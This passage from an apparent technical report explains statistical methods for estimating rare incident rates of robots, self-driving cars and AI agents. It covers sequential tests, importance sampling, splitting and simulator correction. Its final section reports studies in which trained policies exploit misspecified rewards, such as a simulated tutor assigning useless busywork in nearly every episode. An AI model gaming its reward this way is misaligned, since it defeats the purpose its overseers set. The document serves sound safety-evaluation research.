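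With no incidents, the ratio reaches 16 when 0.5T = ln 16, after about 555,000 episodes. Each incident adds another 139,000 episodes.

| Incidents so far | Episodes needed to conclude that the rate has halved | Conclude that it has not if this many incidents occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 555,000 | – |
| 1 | 693,000 | – |
| 3 | 970,000 | 104,000 episodes |
| 5 | 1.25 million | 382,000 episodes |
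| 10 | 1.94 million | 1.07 million episodes |

On average, the test takes about 1.3 million episodes if the rate has halved and about 0.8 million if it has not changed. A fixed-sample test with similar error rates always takes about 1.9 million. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average to choose between two given rates. (The thresholds are slightly approximate. In this example the true chance of a false alarm is 5.3%, and the power is 84%.)

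The test compares only two rates, so the conclusion "the rate has halved" is stronger than the evidence for it. If the new version's true rate were 0.72 per 100,000 episodes, a reduction of 28%, the test would still indicate a halving about 39% of the time. Reaching the upper threshold is good evidence of a reduction, but the developer needs an interval to estimate its size.

The calculation also treats the old rate as known. If it isn't, the developer can run both versions side by side with equal exposure and record which version each incident comes from, as in the conditional binomial test. If the new version has half the old rate, a third of the incidents should come from it, compared with half if the rates are equal. The likelihood ratio then rises by a third with each incident from the old version and falls by a third with each incident from the new one. Ten incidents in a row from the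 old version are enough to take the ratio past 16.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the developer checks the data once, at a planned point. A *confidence sequence* gives a new interval at every check, and in 95% of repetitions of the whole measurement, all of its intervals contain the true rate. The developer can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

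The price is a wider interval. For the first section's example of 10 incidents in 20 million miles, the ordinary interval is 0.24 to 0.92 per million miles. One confidence sequence gives 0.16 to 1.13, which is about 40% wider. (There are many ways to construct one. This version averages over possible rates with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1 per million miles.)

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for comparing two robot policies that shows how such guarantees work. The test starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, the researcher multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, is like the size of a bet, and the researcher must choose it before seeing that pair's results.

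With ξ = 0.5, the score grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and falls by half when only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check the score after every trial and declare the new policy better if the score reaches 20. This takes at least eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds. A confidence sequence applies the same principle to every possible rate at once and excludes a rate when the score against it reaches 20.

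An evidence score can also be carried across software updates. In Wald's example, suppose the developer releases several versions during the test and raises the upper threshold from 16 to 20. If every version had at least the old rate, the likelihood ratio would still not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. Reaching it is evidence that at least one version had a lower rate, but it does not show which one, and the current version's rate could still be higher than the old one.

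### How many trials early stopping saves

Robot experiments are slow because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, so researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials. In one 2025 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a two-armed robot folded a towel. An early version of its policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. Three sequential tests, including the team's own, would have detected the improvement after 17 to 23 trials of each version, less than half the number run.

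Smaller differences took much longer to detect. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, one policy succeeded in 68% of 100 trials and another in 76%, and all of the tests were inconclusive. If those were the true success rates, a reliable comparison would need about 500 trials with each policy. In three simulated tasks with a combined limit of 1,500 trials per policy, the team's test needed 392, compared with 554 and 578 for the other two tests. Unlike some sequential methods, the team's test requires the researcher to set a maximum number of trials in advance.

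For most tests that recorded only success or failure, the 2026 paper found smaller savings of 25% to 35% in simulation and 16% to 25% on real robots. Giving partial credit for completed steps raised the saving in simulation to about 70%. The equivalent for safety would be counting near misses, which would have the same drawbacks as any other substitute for serious incidents.

Early stopping does not make rare incidents much easier to study. In Wald's example, it reduces the number of episodes by about a third when the rate has halved, but the developer still needs over a million episodes on average.

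### Fifty runs of one scenario

These tests assume that the trials are independent. Developers often run the same scenario many times, and if the policy fails once in a scenario, it is more likely to fail there again. With m episodes per scenario and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be with independent episodes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

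Statisticians call this the *design effect*. With 50 episodes and ρ = 0.1, it is 5.9, so the 50 episodes give about as much information as 8.5 independent ones. Running the scenario 1,000 times would raise the equivalent number of independent episodes only to 9.9. Because that number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10, the developer learns more from adding new scenarios than from repeating this one.

A correlation of 0.1 can describe quite an extreme pattern. Suppose a coding agent causes an incident 10% of the time in one scenario out of every hundred, and never in the other 99. Its overall rate is 1 in 1,000, and the correlation is about 0.1. If the developer tests 40 scenarios 50 times each, there is a 67% chance that none of them is the dangerous kind, in which case all 2,000 episodes would be free of incidents.

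The towel experiment ran ten trials from each of five starting positions. If results from the same position had a correlation of 0.1, those 50 trials would be worth about 26 independent ones. The smaller number matters only if the researchers want to draw conclusions about other positions. The repeated trials are good evidence for a claim about the same five.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of language-model agents in digital workspaces, accounts for the similarity between test cases from the same task by resampling whole tasks. It has 76 source tasks, each with several test cases derived from it. To calculate a 95% interval for the risk rate, it draws 76 tasks at random with replacement, includes all the cases from each, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this 5,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Drawing individual cases would ignore their similarity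 and usually make the interval too narrow. The method doesn't give a useful interval if no incident has occurred, because every resample also contains zero incidents and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

### When the mix of use changes

A fleet's incident rate can also fall because the cars now drive in easier places. Suppose a fleet had the same injury-crash rates as Waymo's human benchmarks (1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco) and drove half its miles in each city. Its overall rate would be 4.33. If it then did 80% of its driving in Phoenix, the rate would fall by a third, to 2.90, with no improvement in the software.

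The change in mix can even hide a deterioration. In this table, the new version is 10% worse than the old one in both cities.

| | Phoenix rate | San Francisco rate | Share of miles in Phoenix | Overall rate | Rate with miles split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.95 | 6.71 | 50% | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| New version | 2.15 | 7.38 | 80% | 3.19 | 4.76 |

The overall rate falls by 26%, but calculating the rate separately for each city, which is called *stratifying*, reveals the increase. To get a single figure, the developer can then weight both versions' city rates by the same mix of miles. In the last column, which does this, the new version's rate is 10% higher.

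If there are too few incidents to estimate a separate rate for each city, the developer can compare totals. Suppose the new version drives 16 million miles in Phoenix and 4 million in San Francisco. At the old version's rates, it would have 16 × 1.95 + 4 × 6.71, or about 58 crashes. It actually has about 64, which is again 10% more. That difference would not be significant with so few crashes, but a change in the mix of cities no longer looks like an improvement. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within a city in a similar way, using human crash rates instead of an old version's.

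For a coding agent, the strata could be types of task, such as writing documentation and changing a live database. The update itself may change the mix of tasks. If a new version is more capable, people may trust it with riskier tasks, and its overall incident rate could rise even if it is safer at every type of task.

Stratifying corrects only for conditions that the developer has recorded, and only if both versions have operated in each one. It is more reliable to keep the old version running alongside the new one and randomly assign cars or tasks to each. Traffic, weather and task difficulty then differ between the versions only by chance, as do any conditions that nobody thought to record.

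## How can rare failures be estimated with fewer trials?

Stopping a test early saves perhaps a third of the trials, which is little help when failures are very rare. Choosing which situations to test saves more trials.

The usual method, *direct sampling*, runs the policy under its normal conditions and counts the failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) study a policy that controls a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, as it walks over random bumps and dips. It fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, by falling, colliding, getting stuck or running out of time. Direct sampling would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100, the number the square-root rule requires for a relative standard error of 10%. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement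 Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with the same precision would take 100 billion episodes.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* tests more often where failures are likely and then reweights the results to recover the true rate. Let P(s) be the probability of scenario s in normal use, and f(s) the probability that the policy fails in it. The failure rate is μ = Σ P(s) · f(s), summed over all scenarios. The developer draws test scenarios from a different distribution q(s), called the *proposal distribution*, and gives each failure the weight

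w(s) = P(s) / q(s)

If the test makes a scenario 50 times as common as it is in normal use, each failure in that scenario gets a weight of one fiftieth. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of test episodes.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true rate. To see why, take the average contribution of a single episode:

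Σ q(s) · [P(s) / q(s)] · f(s) = Σ P(s) · f(s) = μ

The proposal cancels out. This works only if q(s) is above zero in every scenario where the policy can fail in normal use.

Suppose 1% of a coding agent's tasks involve a live database, and the agent causes an incident in 2% of those. It never causes one in other tasks, so its true rate is 2 per 10,000 tasks. The developer runs 10,000 episodes and makes half of them database tasks.

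| | Database tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share in normal use | 1% | 99% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of an incident | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected incidents | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is (100 × 0.02) / 10,000, which is again 2 per 10,000. With about 100 incidents, its relative standard error is 10%. Direct sampling would produce only two incidents in 10,000 episodes and need 500,000 episodes for the same precision.

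If the scenario fully determined the outcome, an ideal proposal would draw only failing scenarios, each in proportion to its probability in normal use. Every draw would then have the same weight, the failure rate μ, so a single episode would give the exact rate. But building this proposal requires knowing all the failures and the rate in advance, so practical methods approximate it.

For the Go2 robot, He and colleagues trained a neural network to score how dangerous each of 10,000 possible bumps and dips would be at the robot's next step. If the highest score is above 0.3, the simulator usually picks terrain in proportion to the scores, with a 1% chance of picking uniformly so that no terrain has zero probability. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps.

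The researchers ran about 120,000 episodes each of the original policy and an improved one, which switches to a specialist trained on risky terrain when the danger score passes a threshold. The original failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 expected under direct sampling. After weighting, its failure rate was 3.58 per 10,000 episodes, and the improved policy's was 1.47, a reduction of 59%. Training the specialist reduced the rate to 2.43, and lowering the threshold reduced it further to 1.47.

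Direct sampling would probably have detected this reduction with the same number of episodes, because the expected counts of 43 and 18 differ significantly. Importance sampling can estimate the size of the reduction more precisely, but 681 weighted failures give less precision than 681 ordinary ones, because a few with large weights can dominate the sum.

### Approaching a failure in stages

The developer of the coding agent knew which tasks were dangerous. A developer who doesn't know this has to learn a proposal from the test. The *cross-entropy method* does this in rounds. In each round, the developer ranks the episodes by how close they came to failure, treats the closest tenth as failures, and adjusts the proposal to make similar episodes more likely. The rounds continue until the closest tenth are real failures.

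Suppose a simulated robot falls whenever a gust of wind is more than four standard deviations above average. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 32,000 episodes. The developer doesn't know this threshold but can measure how far the robot tilts, which increases with gust strength.

The first 1,000 episodes will probably include no falls. In the 100 with the largest tilt, the gusts average 1.8 standard deviations above normal, so the developer centers the next round's gusts there. After the second round, the developer moves the center to 3.3. In the third, about a quarter of the episodes end in a fall, and the developer uses those falls to move the center to 4.2. In the fourth, 59% end in a fall, and 1,000 episodes are enough to estimate the fall rate under normal gusts with a relative standard error of about 7%. The four rounds take 4,000 episodes, while direct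 sampling would need about 7 million for the same precision.

*Splitting* breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. An engineering version, *subset simulation*, comes from Au and Beck (2001), according to *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021). The failure probability is a product:

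P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

A car might come within five meters of a pedestrian, then within two, then hit them. The developer runs 1,000 episodes, keeps the 100 in which the car came closest to the pedestrian, and creates new episodes by slightly varying them, keeping only those in which the car comes at least as close. The closest tenth of the new set defines the next stage. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure probability is one in a million.

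Those six stages take about 6,000 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the relative standard error would be 23%, and direct sampling would need about 19 million episodes to match it. The real saving is smaller because variations of the same episode resemble each other. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to a simulated car that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000.

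The cross-entropy method and splitting both need a graded measure of closeness to failure, such as tilt or distance. If the developer can see only whether an episode failed, all the successful episodes score the same, so the developer can't select the tenth that came closest to failing. Driving has many graded measures. In simulated tests, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Measuring how close a coding agent came to deleting a database is much harder.

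A badly chosen measure can also lead the search to the wrong failures. If the developer ranks episodes by the distance to the car in front, the search will move toward rear-end collisions and may never find crashes in which the software fails to detect a cyclist.

### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) developed a method that needs only a record of which episodes failed. They studied two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid with 21 joint movements failed if it fell. In the other, a car driving around a track failed if it hit a wall.

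After training for about 300,000 episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. The researchers wanted a neural network to predict which starting poses would lead to a fall. Collecting enough falls from the finished agent to train the network would have taken far more episodes than training the agent itself.

They trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent instead, which had fallen much more often. The data already existed, because the training process had recorded each starting pose and its outcome. For each episode, the predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could learn how the risk changed as the agent improved. The researchers left out the earliest part of training, when the agent fell all the time.

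The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related situations. The proposal depends only on the relative risk of different poses, so it stays the same even if the predictor overstates every pose's risk by a factor of 100.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers drew random poses and ran each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They ran a pose with a predicted risk of 1% one time in ten, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% one time in a hundred. Skipping a pose took very little computation because the predictor is much faster than the simulator. They then weighted the results to correct for the skipped poses. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are correct and the outcome still depends partly on chance after the run starts.

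| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, direct sampling (median agent) | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 33 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three, direct sampling | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The estimates in the last two rows had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. With direct sampling, 510,000 humanoid episodes contain fewer than five falls on average. The estimate is off by more than a factor of three mainly when there are no falls or only one, which happens about 5% of the time.

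The predictor made finding a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. The researchers could find a failure by concentrating on the most dangerous poses, but to estimate the rate they also had to sample less dangerous poses, which together can account for many of the falls. How much a method speeds up finding failures is therefore a poor guide to how much it speeds up measuring their rate.

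A simpler method reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It often beat direct sampling, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, probably because that agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming safe in general.

The researchers also tried to find the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of direct sampling, 36 versions had never fallen, so direct sampling could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers quickly identified the weaker versions, and the version they selected was more than three times as reliable as the one direct sampling would choose on average. Measuring the true failure rates took 8 million episodes, and two versions still had not fallen.

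### Later work on driving and robots

The starting pose is only one source of danger. On a road, other drivers act throughout the episode, and a crash may require several of them to do something unusual at the right moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a simulator in which the surrounding cars behave as they do in real traffic data, except that a neural network occasionally makes one of them cut in or brake dangerously.

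Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of driving is harmless and contains no information about crashes. The researchers therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data. In one experiment this left 0.7% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes from these but not from the full data.

In the main test, each episode was 400 meters of driving on a two-lane highway. The test car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 episodes, but in normal traffic it would have crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million. The average weight of a crash was therefore about 1/20,000. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took about 91,000 episodes, compared with 190 million for direct sampling.

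Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million episodes of direct sampling. At the estimated rate, that many episodes would include only about 37 crashes, so the check could detect a large error but not one of 10% or 20%.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, direct sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track. That is too many to run with a real car, so there is no direct result to compare these estimates with.

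*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related methods to a commercial self-driving truck system for the first time. Both found failures where direct sampling had found none. The study also grouped the failures by the sensor errors that led to them, so that engineers could trace them to flaws in the truck's perception software. To estimate a failure rate, however, the developer would also need to know how likely each failure is in normal use.

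### When the proposal misses a type of failure

Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate and give a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. This happens when the proposal has poor *coverage*, meaning it rarely or never produces some type of failure that occurs in normal use.

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example also leaks a password in 3 of every 10,000 tasks that don't involve a database. Its true incident rate is then about 5 per 10,000 instead of 2. The developer believes that only database tasks are dangerous, so it makes them 99% of a 10,000-episode test.

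The test has about 198 database incidents but only 100 other tasks, so there is a 97% chance that no passwords leak. If none leak, the estimate is 2 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.3, and the true rate is far outside that interval.

In the remaining 3% of tests, at least one password leaks. A single leak has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 100 per 10,000, twenty times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, so the method is still unbiased. But a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly report less than half the true rate.

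*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that this can happen without showing in the data, because the measured error is also small. The same problem, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls "under-coverage", affects methods that alter a language model's output distribution.

Methods that learn a proposal are especially prone to this because they learn from the failures they have already found. If the first falls in a robot test are all to the left, the next round will produce more falls to the left. Corso and colleagues show that adaptive stress testing, a widely used search method, settled on a single way of making a simulated pendulum fall over. They address this by training several proposals and combining their samples. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025)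 also warns that estimates become less stable when there are several separate types of failure.

Feng and colleagues saw the problem in their tests. When they trained the surrounding cars on data from the network's current behavior, crashes became more frequent during training, an apparent improvement, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Training on data from a fixed, more varied pattern of behavior corrected this.

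The Go2 study may have this kind of weakness, because the same network selects the test terrain and triggers the robot's switch to the specialist. If the network fails to recognize a dangerous kind of terrain, the robot won't switch when it should, and the test will rarely include that terrain. The 1% of uniform sampling keeps the estimate unbiased, but the few failures it finds could have very large weights.

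### Checking coverage

One check is to average the weights of all episodes, including the successful ones. The average should be close to 1, because Σ q(s) · P(s)/q(s) = Σ P(s) = 1. If the developer had tested only database tasks, every weight would be 0.01, and the check would show that 99% of normal use was missing. But with 1% other tasks in the test, the average is 1, and the check doesn't detect the problem.

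The *effective sample size* is more sensitive. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the password example it is about 102, although the developer ran 10,000 episodes, because the estimate for normal use as a whole depends almost entirely on the 100 other tasks. A low number is a warning but doesn't prove there is an error, since it would be just as low if the other tasks were safe.

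He and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.4 for 50 test scenes, chosen by importance sampling, in which a real robot arm puts a banana on a plate. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11.2%, with an interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Direct sampling with 50 trials would give an interval of about 9 percentage points either side, so the weighted estimate looks more precise. That may be a real gain, or the 50 scenes may have missed a type of failure, and it is impossible to tell which from the interval alone.

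Developers can reduce this problem by drawing some of the test episodes from normal use, which Corso and colleagues call *defensive importance sampling*. If half the episodes come from normal use, no weight can exceed 2. Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct sampling alongside the weighted test, and using the direct result if direct sampling finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

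The normal episodes also put an upper limit on how often failures missed by the proposal could occur. By the rule of three, 5,000 normal episodes without an unexpected type of failure show that such failures occur in fewer than 6 of every 10,000 episodes. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 normal episodes. Importance sampling can therefore measure known types of failure with few episodes, but ruling out unknown types by testing alone takes as many episodes as direct sampling.

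Avoiding this requires other knowledge about where failures can occur. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) recommends a proposal with a separate component for each region of failures, which guarantees an efficient estimate if the developer has found all the important regions. Developers may be able to prove that they have for a simple controller, but it is rarely clear how they could for a large neural network. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a guarantee for a limited number of samples, but such guarantees usually require the weights to be bounded.

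A developer can also try the method on an easier problem where direct sampling is practical, such as an older version of the policy that fails more often. Uesato and colleagues confirmed that their method worked on the humanoid by also running 20 million episodes of direct sampling. If the method underestimates the older version's failure rate, the developer shouldn't trust it for the new one. An accurate estimate for the older version is weaker evidence that the method will work on the new one, which may fail in different ways.

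### From a simulated rate to a real one

Nearly all of these savings depend on a simulator, because a developer cannot make real pedestrians step into the road more often. A weighted estimate then recovers the failure rate under the simulator's normal conditions. For the Go2 robot, those conditions make all 10,000 bumps and dips equally likely. Real hillsides are different, so the rate of 3.58 failures per 10,000 episodes does not predict how often the robot would fail on real walks. For driving, Feng and colleagues took the behavior of other cars from real traffic data, which is closer to real use, but they did not vary the weather.

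The simulator can also mispredict what happens in a given scenario, for example if its floor is less slippery than a real one. Running more simulated episodes narrows the confidence interval around the simulator's estimate but doesn't correct this error.

A few real trials can correct part of the error if the developer repeats each one in the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this method SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate is

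real rate ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose a robot arm drops an object in 4% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 100 paired trials, it drops the object 8 times in reality and 5 times in the simulator. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the simulated 4% gives an estimated real rate of 7%.

This estimate is more precise when the real and simulated results disagree less often. If four of the drops occurred in both, four occurred only in reality and one only in the simulator. The standard error is then about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 100 real trials alone. If none of the drops had coincided, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

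Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato. In the test, it had to pick up about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72.

With 60 paired objects and no further simulation, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. By the paper's estimate, reaching this precision took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have without simulation.

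For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers removed the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation gave no benefit. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, this form of the method helps only if their correlation ρ is above 0.5, because the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores.

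More simulation does not remove this limit. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials for the second policy, but the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

The method therefore corrects a failure rate of 10% much better than one of 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate, 60 pairs would almost certainly include no real failures, and the correction would be zero or close to it. By the rule of three, failures that the simulator misses could still occur in up to 5% of real episodes.

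Importance sampling can help choose the real trials if the dangerous situations are recognizable. Suppose a simulator indicates that nearly all failures occur in 1% of scenarios. If 300 real trials in those scenarios produce no failure, the failure rate there is below 1%, so those scenarios add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Direct sampling would need 30,000 real trials to reach that bound. But the 300 trials provide no evidence about the other 99% of scenarios, where the developer still relies on the simulator.

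## Does reward convergence in training predict the incident rate?

The policies in this section come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects in one episode. *Reward convergence* is the point at which average return stops improving noticeably, and developers often treat it as a sign that training is finished. Although training can run for millions of episodes, far more than most safety tests, reward convergence is poor evidence about rare incidents because they hardly affect the average return.

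### What a flat curve can hide

Suppose each incident costs the policy a penalty C and occurs with probability p in each episode. If R is the average reward for the task itself, then

average return = R − C · p

With a penalty of 100, incidents in 1 of every 100 episodes lower the average return by 1 point, while incidents in 1 of every 100,000 lower it by only 0.001. Return also varies between episodes for harmless reasons, say with a standard deviation of 10. If each point on the training curve averages 1,000 episodes, its standard error is about 0.32, so the curve looks equally flat whether the incident rate p is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

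Now suppose that further training halves p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Average return rises by 100 × 0.000005, or 0.0005. For a standard deviation σ and a difference δ between two averages, the number of episodes needed to detect the difference is

n per policy = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

With 80% power, this gives 2 × 7.85 × 100 / 0.0005², or about 6.3 billion episodes per policy. Counting incidents takes about 4.9 million by the earlier sample-size formula, almost 1,300 times fewer.

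| Incident probability before it halves | Loss of average return | Episodes per policy, using average return | Episodes per policy, counting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 490 | 490 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 11,000 | 4,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 675,000 | 49,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 63 million | 490,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 6.3 billion | 4.9 million |

The return figures include the variation that the incidents themselves cause, which matters only in the top rows. Each tenfold fall in p multiplies the episodes needed by about 10 for counting but by up to 100 for average return. A single incident is easy to recognize because it lowers that episode's return by ten standard deviations, but averaging mixes it with the ordinary variation of thousands of harmless episodes. Counting can also have too little data, as with the 36 humanoid agents that direct sampling could not rank,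 but this happens at much lower incident rates than it does for average return.

A larger penalty makes incidents easier to detect in the average return. If C were 10,000 instead of 100, average return would need about 5.3 million episodes, almost as few as counting incidents, because it would mostly reflect how many incidents occurred. But a large penalty can stop the policy from learning its task. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a reward of at most 1 per time step. When they subtracted more than 1 for each step in which the drone broke a safety limit, training did not converge.

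### Similar returns, different safety

In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) trained a simulated boat to reach random targets without hitting obstacles. They took the most successful models from their three best training runs, which differed only in random seed, and checked them against rules such as "if an obstacle is near on the left, go straight or turn right". They did this by dividing the possible sensor readings into small regions and calculating the share in which a model would break each rule, without sailing the boat.

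For the rule about obstacles on the left, that share averaged 9.3% in one run, 5.3% in another and zero in the third, although the models had similar returns. With a different training algorithm, it was 1.3% in all three runs. So models with similar returns can differ in safety, though they don't always.

These shares are not incident rates, because a boat may meet some readings constantly and others never. Marchesini and colleagues describe the share as an upper bound on the real probability of undesired behavior, but the real probability would be higher than the share for a boat that often meets the readings it handles badly.

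*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures safety by running the policies. It compares seven safety-oriented training methods and one ordinary method, PPO, on eight simulated tasks with three difficulty levels each. In the easiest version of Point Goal, a small robot earns reward by reaching goals and accumulates a safety cost while inside hazard zones. The limit on average cost was 25 per episode.

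| Training method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 |
| PPO (ignores the cost) | 36.6 | 100.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| PPO-Sauté | 33.9 | 94.0 |

PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Sauté earned almost the same reward, but one had nearly four times the other's safety cost. FOCOPS earned the most reward with a quarter of PPO's safety cost, so higher reward did not consistently come with higher safety cost.

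### When the reward leaves out the hazard

Even an exact measurement of average return can be a poor predictor of the incident rate. The reward may leave out the hazard or give it too little weight, random exploration may change how the policy behaves during training, and the conditions of use may differ from those in training.

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) shows the effect of leaving a hazard out of the reward, using a simulated tutor. The tutor earns a reward of 1 for giving the student busywork that teaches nothing and 0.6 for teaching. After 20,000 training episodes, a tutor trained on this reward alone had an average return of 0.999 and broke the rule against busywork in 99.8% of episodes.

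This outcome follows directly from the rewards Olukola and Rahimi chose, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. In a longer version with five concepts to teach, the tutor still chose the empty activity 93% of the time. They also examined data from two real learning platforms, where 26.5% and 3.1% of interactions involved activity without a gain in mastery. These data don't show that a trained policy caused the lack of gain.

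Simulated robots show the same pattern. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran each of their trained policies for 10,000 episodes. A four-legged robot whose training ignored a speed limit failed its walking task in 1.5% of episodes but went over its safety budget in 99.8%. The version with a safety constraint failed the task in 0.8% and never went over the budget. A simulated car never failed its task but went over its safety budget in 19.5% of episodes.

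In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the racing agent with the highest return of those compared (about 2,800) still sometimes drove onto the grass, which counted as unsafe.

### When the penalty is too small

A penalty changes the policy's behavior only if it is larger than the reward the policy gains from the dangerous action. If the tutor lost 0.3 points for each empty activity, that activity would still earn 0.7, more than the 0.6 for teaching. The policy with the highest reward would still break the rule every time.

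When incidents are rare, a tiny gain in reward can outweigh a large increase in the incident rate. With a penalty of 100, raising p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers average return by only 0.009 points. A shortcut that caused this tenfold increase but earned 0.01 more reward would therefore raise average return slightly.

The right weight also depends on the task. One method in CRAX subtracts the safety cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 1. The limit on average safety cost was 25 in both Point Goal and Point Push, where the robot must push a block to a goal. At the easiest level, the method averaged 10 in Point Goal but 151 in Point Push. It met the limit in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and in two at the hardest.

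### Exploration noise

During training, the algorithm adds random variation, called exploration noise, to the policy's actions so that it can discover better ones. Developers usually switch this noise off afterwards. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), for example, reports a training success rate that includes the noise but evaluates each saved version without it.

The noise can hide a change in the policy's own incident rate. Suppose a robot falls in 1 of every 1,000 training episodes, and random actions cause 99% of those falls. Without noise, the robot would fall once in 100,000 episodes. If a later version fell ten times as often without noise, the rate in training would rise only from 1 to 1.09 per 1,000 episodes.

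Switching off the noise doesn't always improve a policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot with a logged training return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps. The final policy, tested without noise, had a return of −628. Some of that drop may come from the remaining 312,000 steps of training, so we can't tell from this single run how much the noise mattered.

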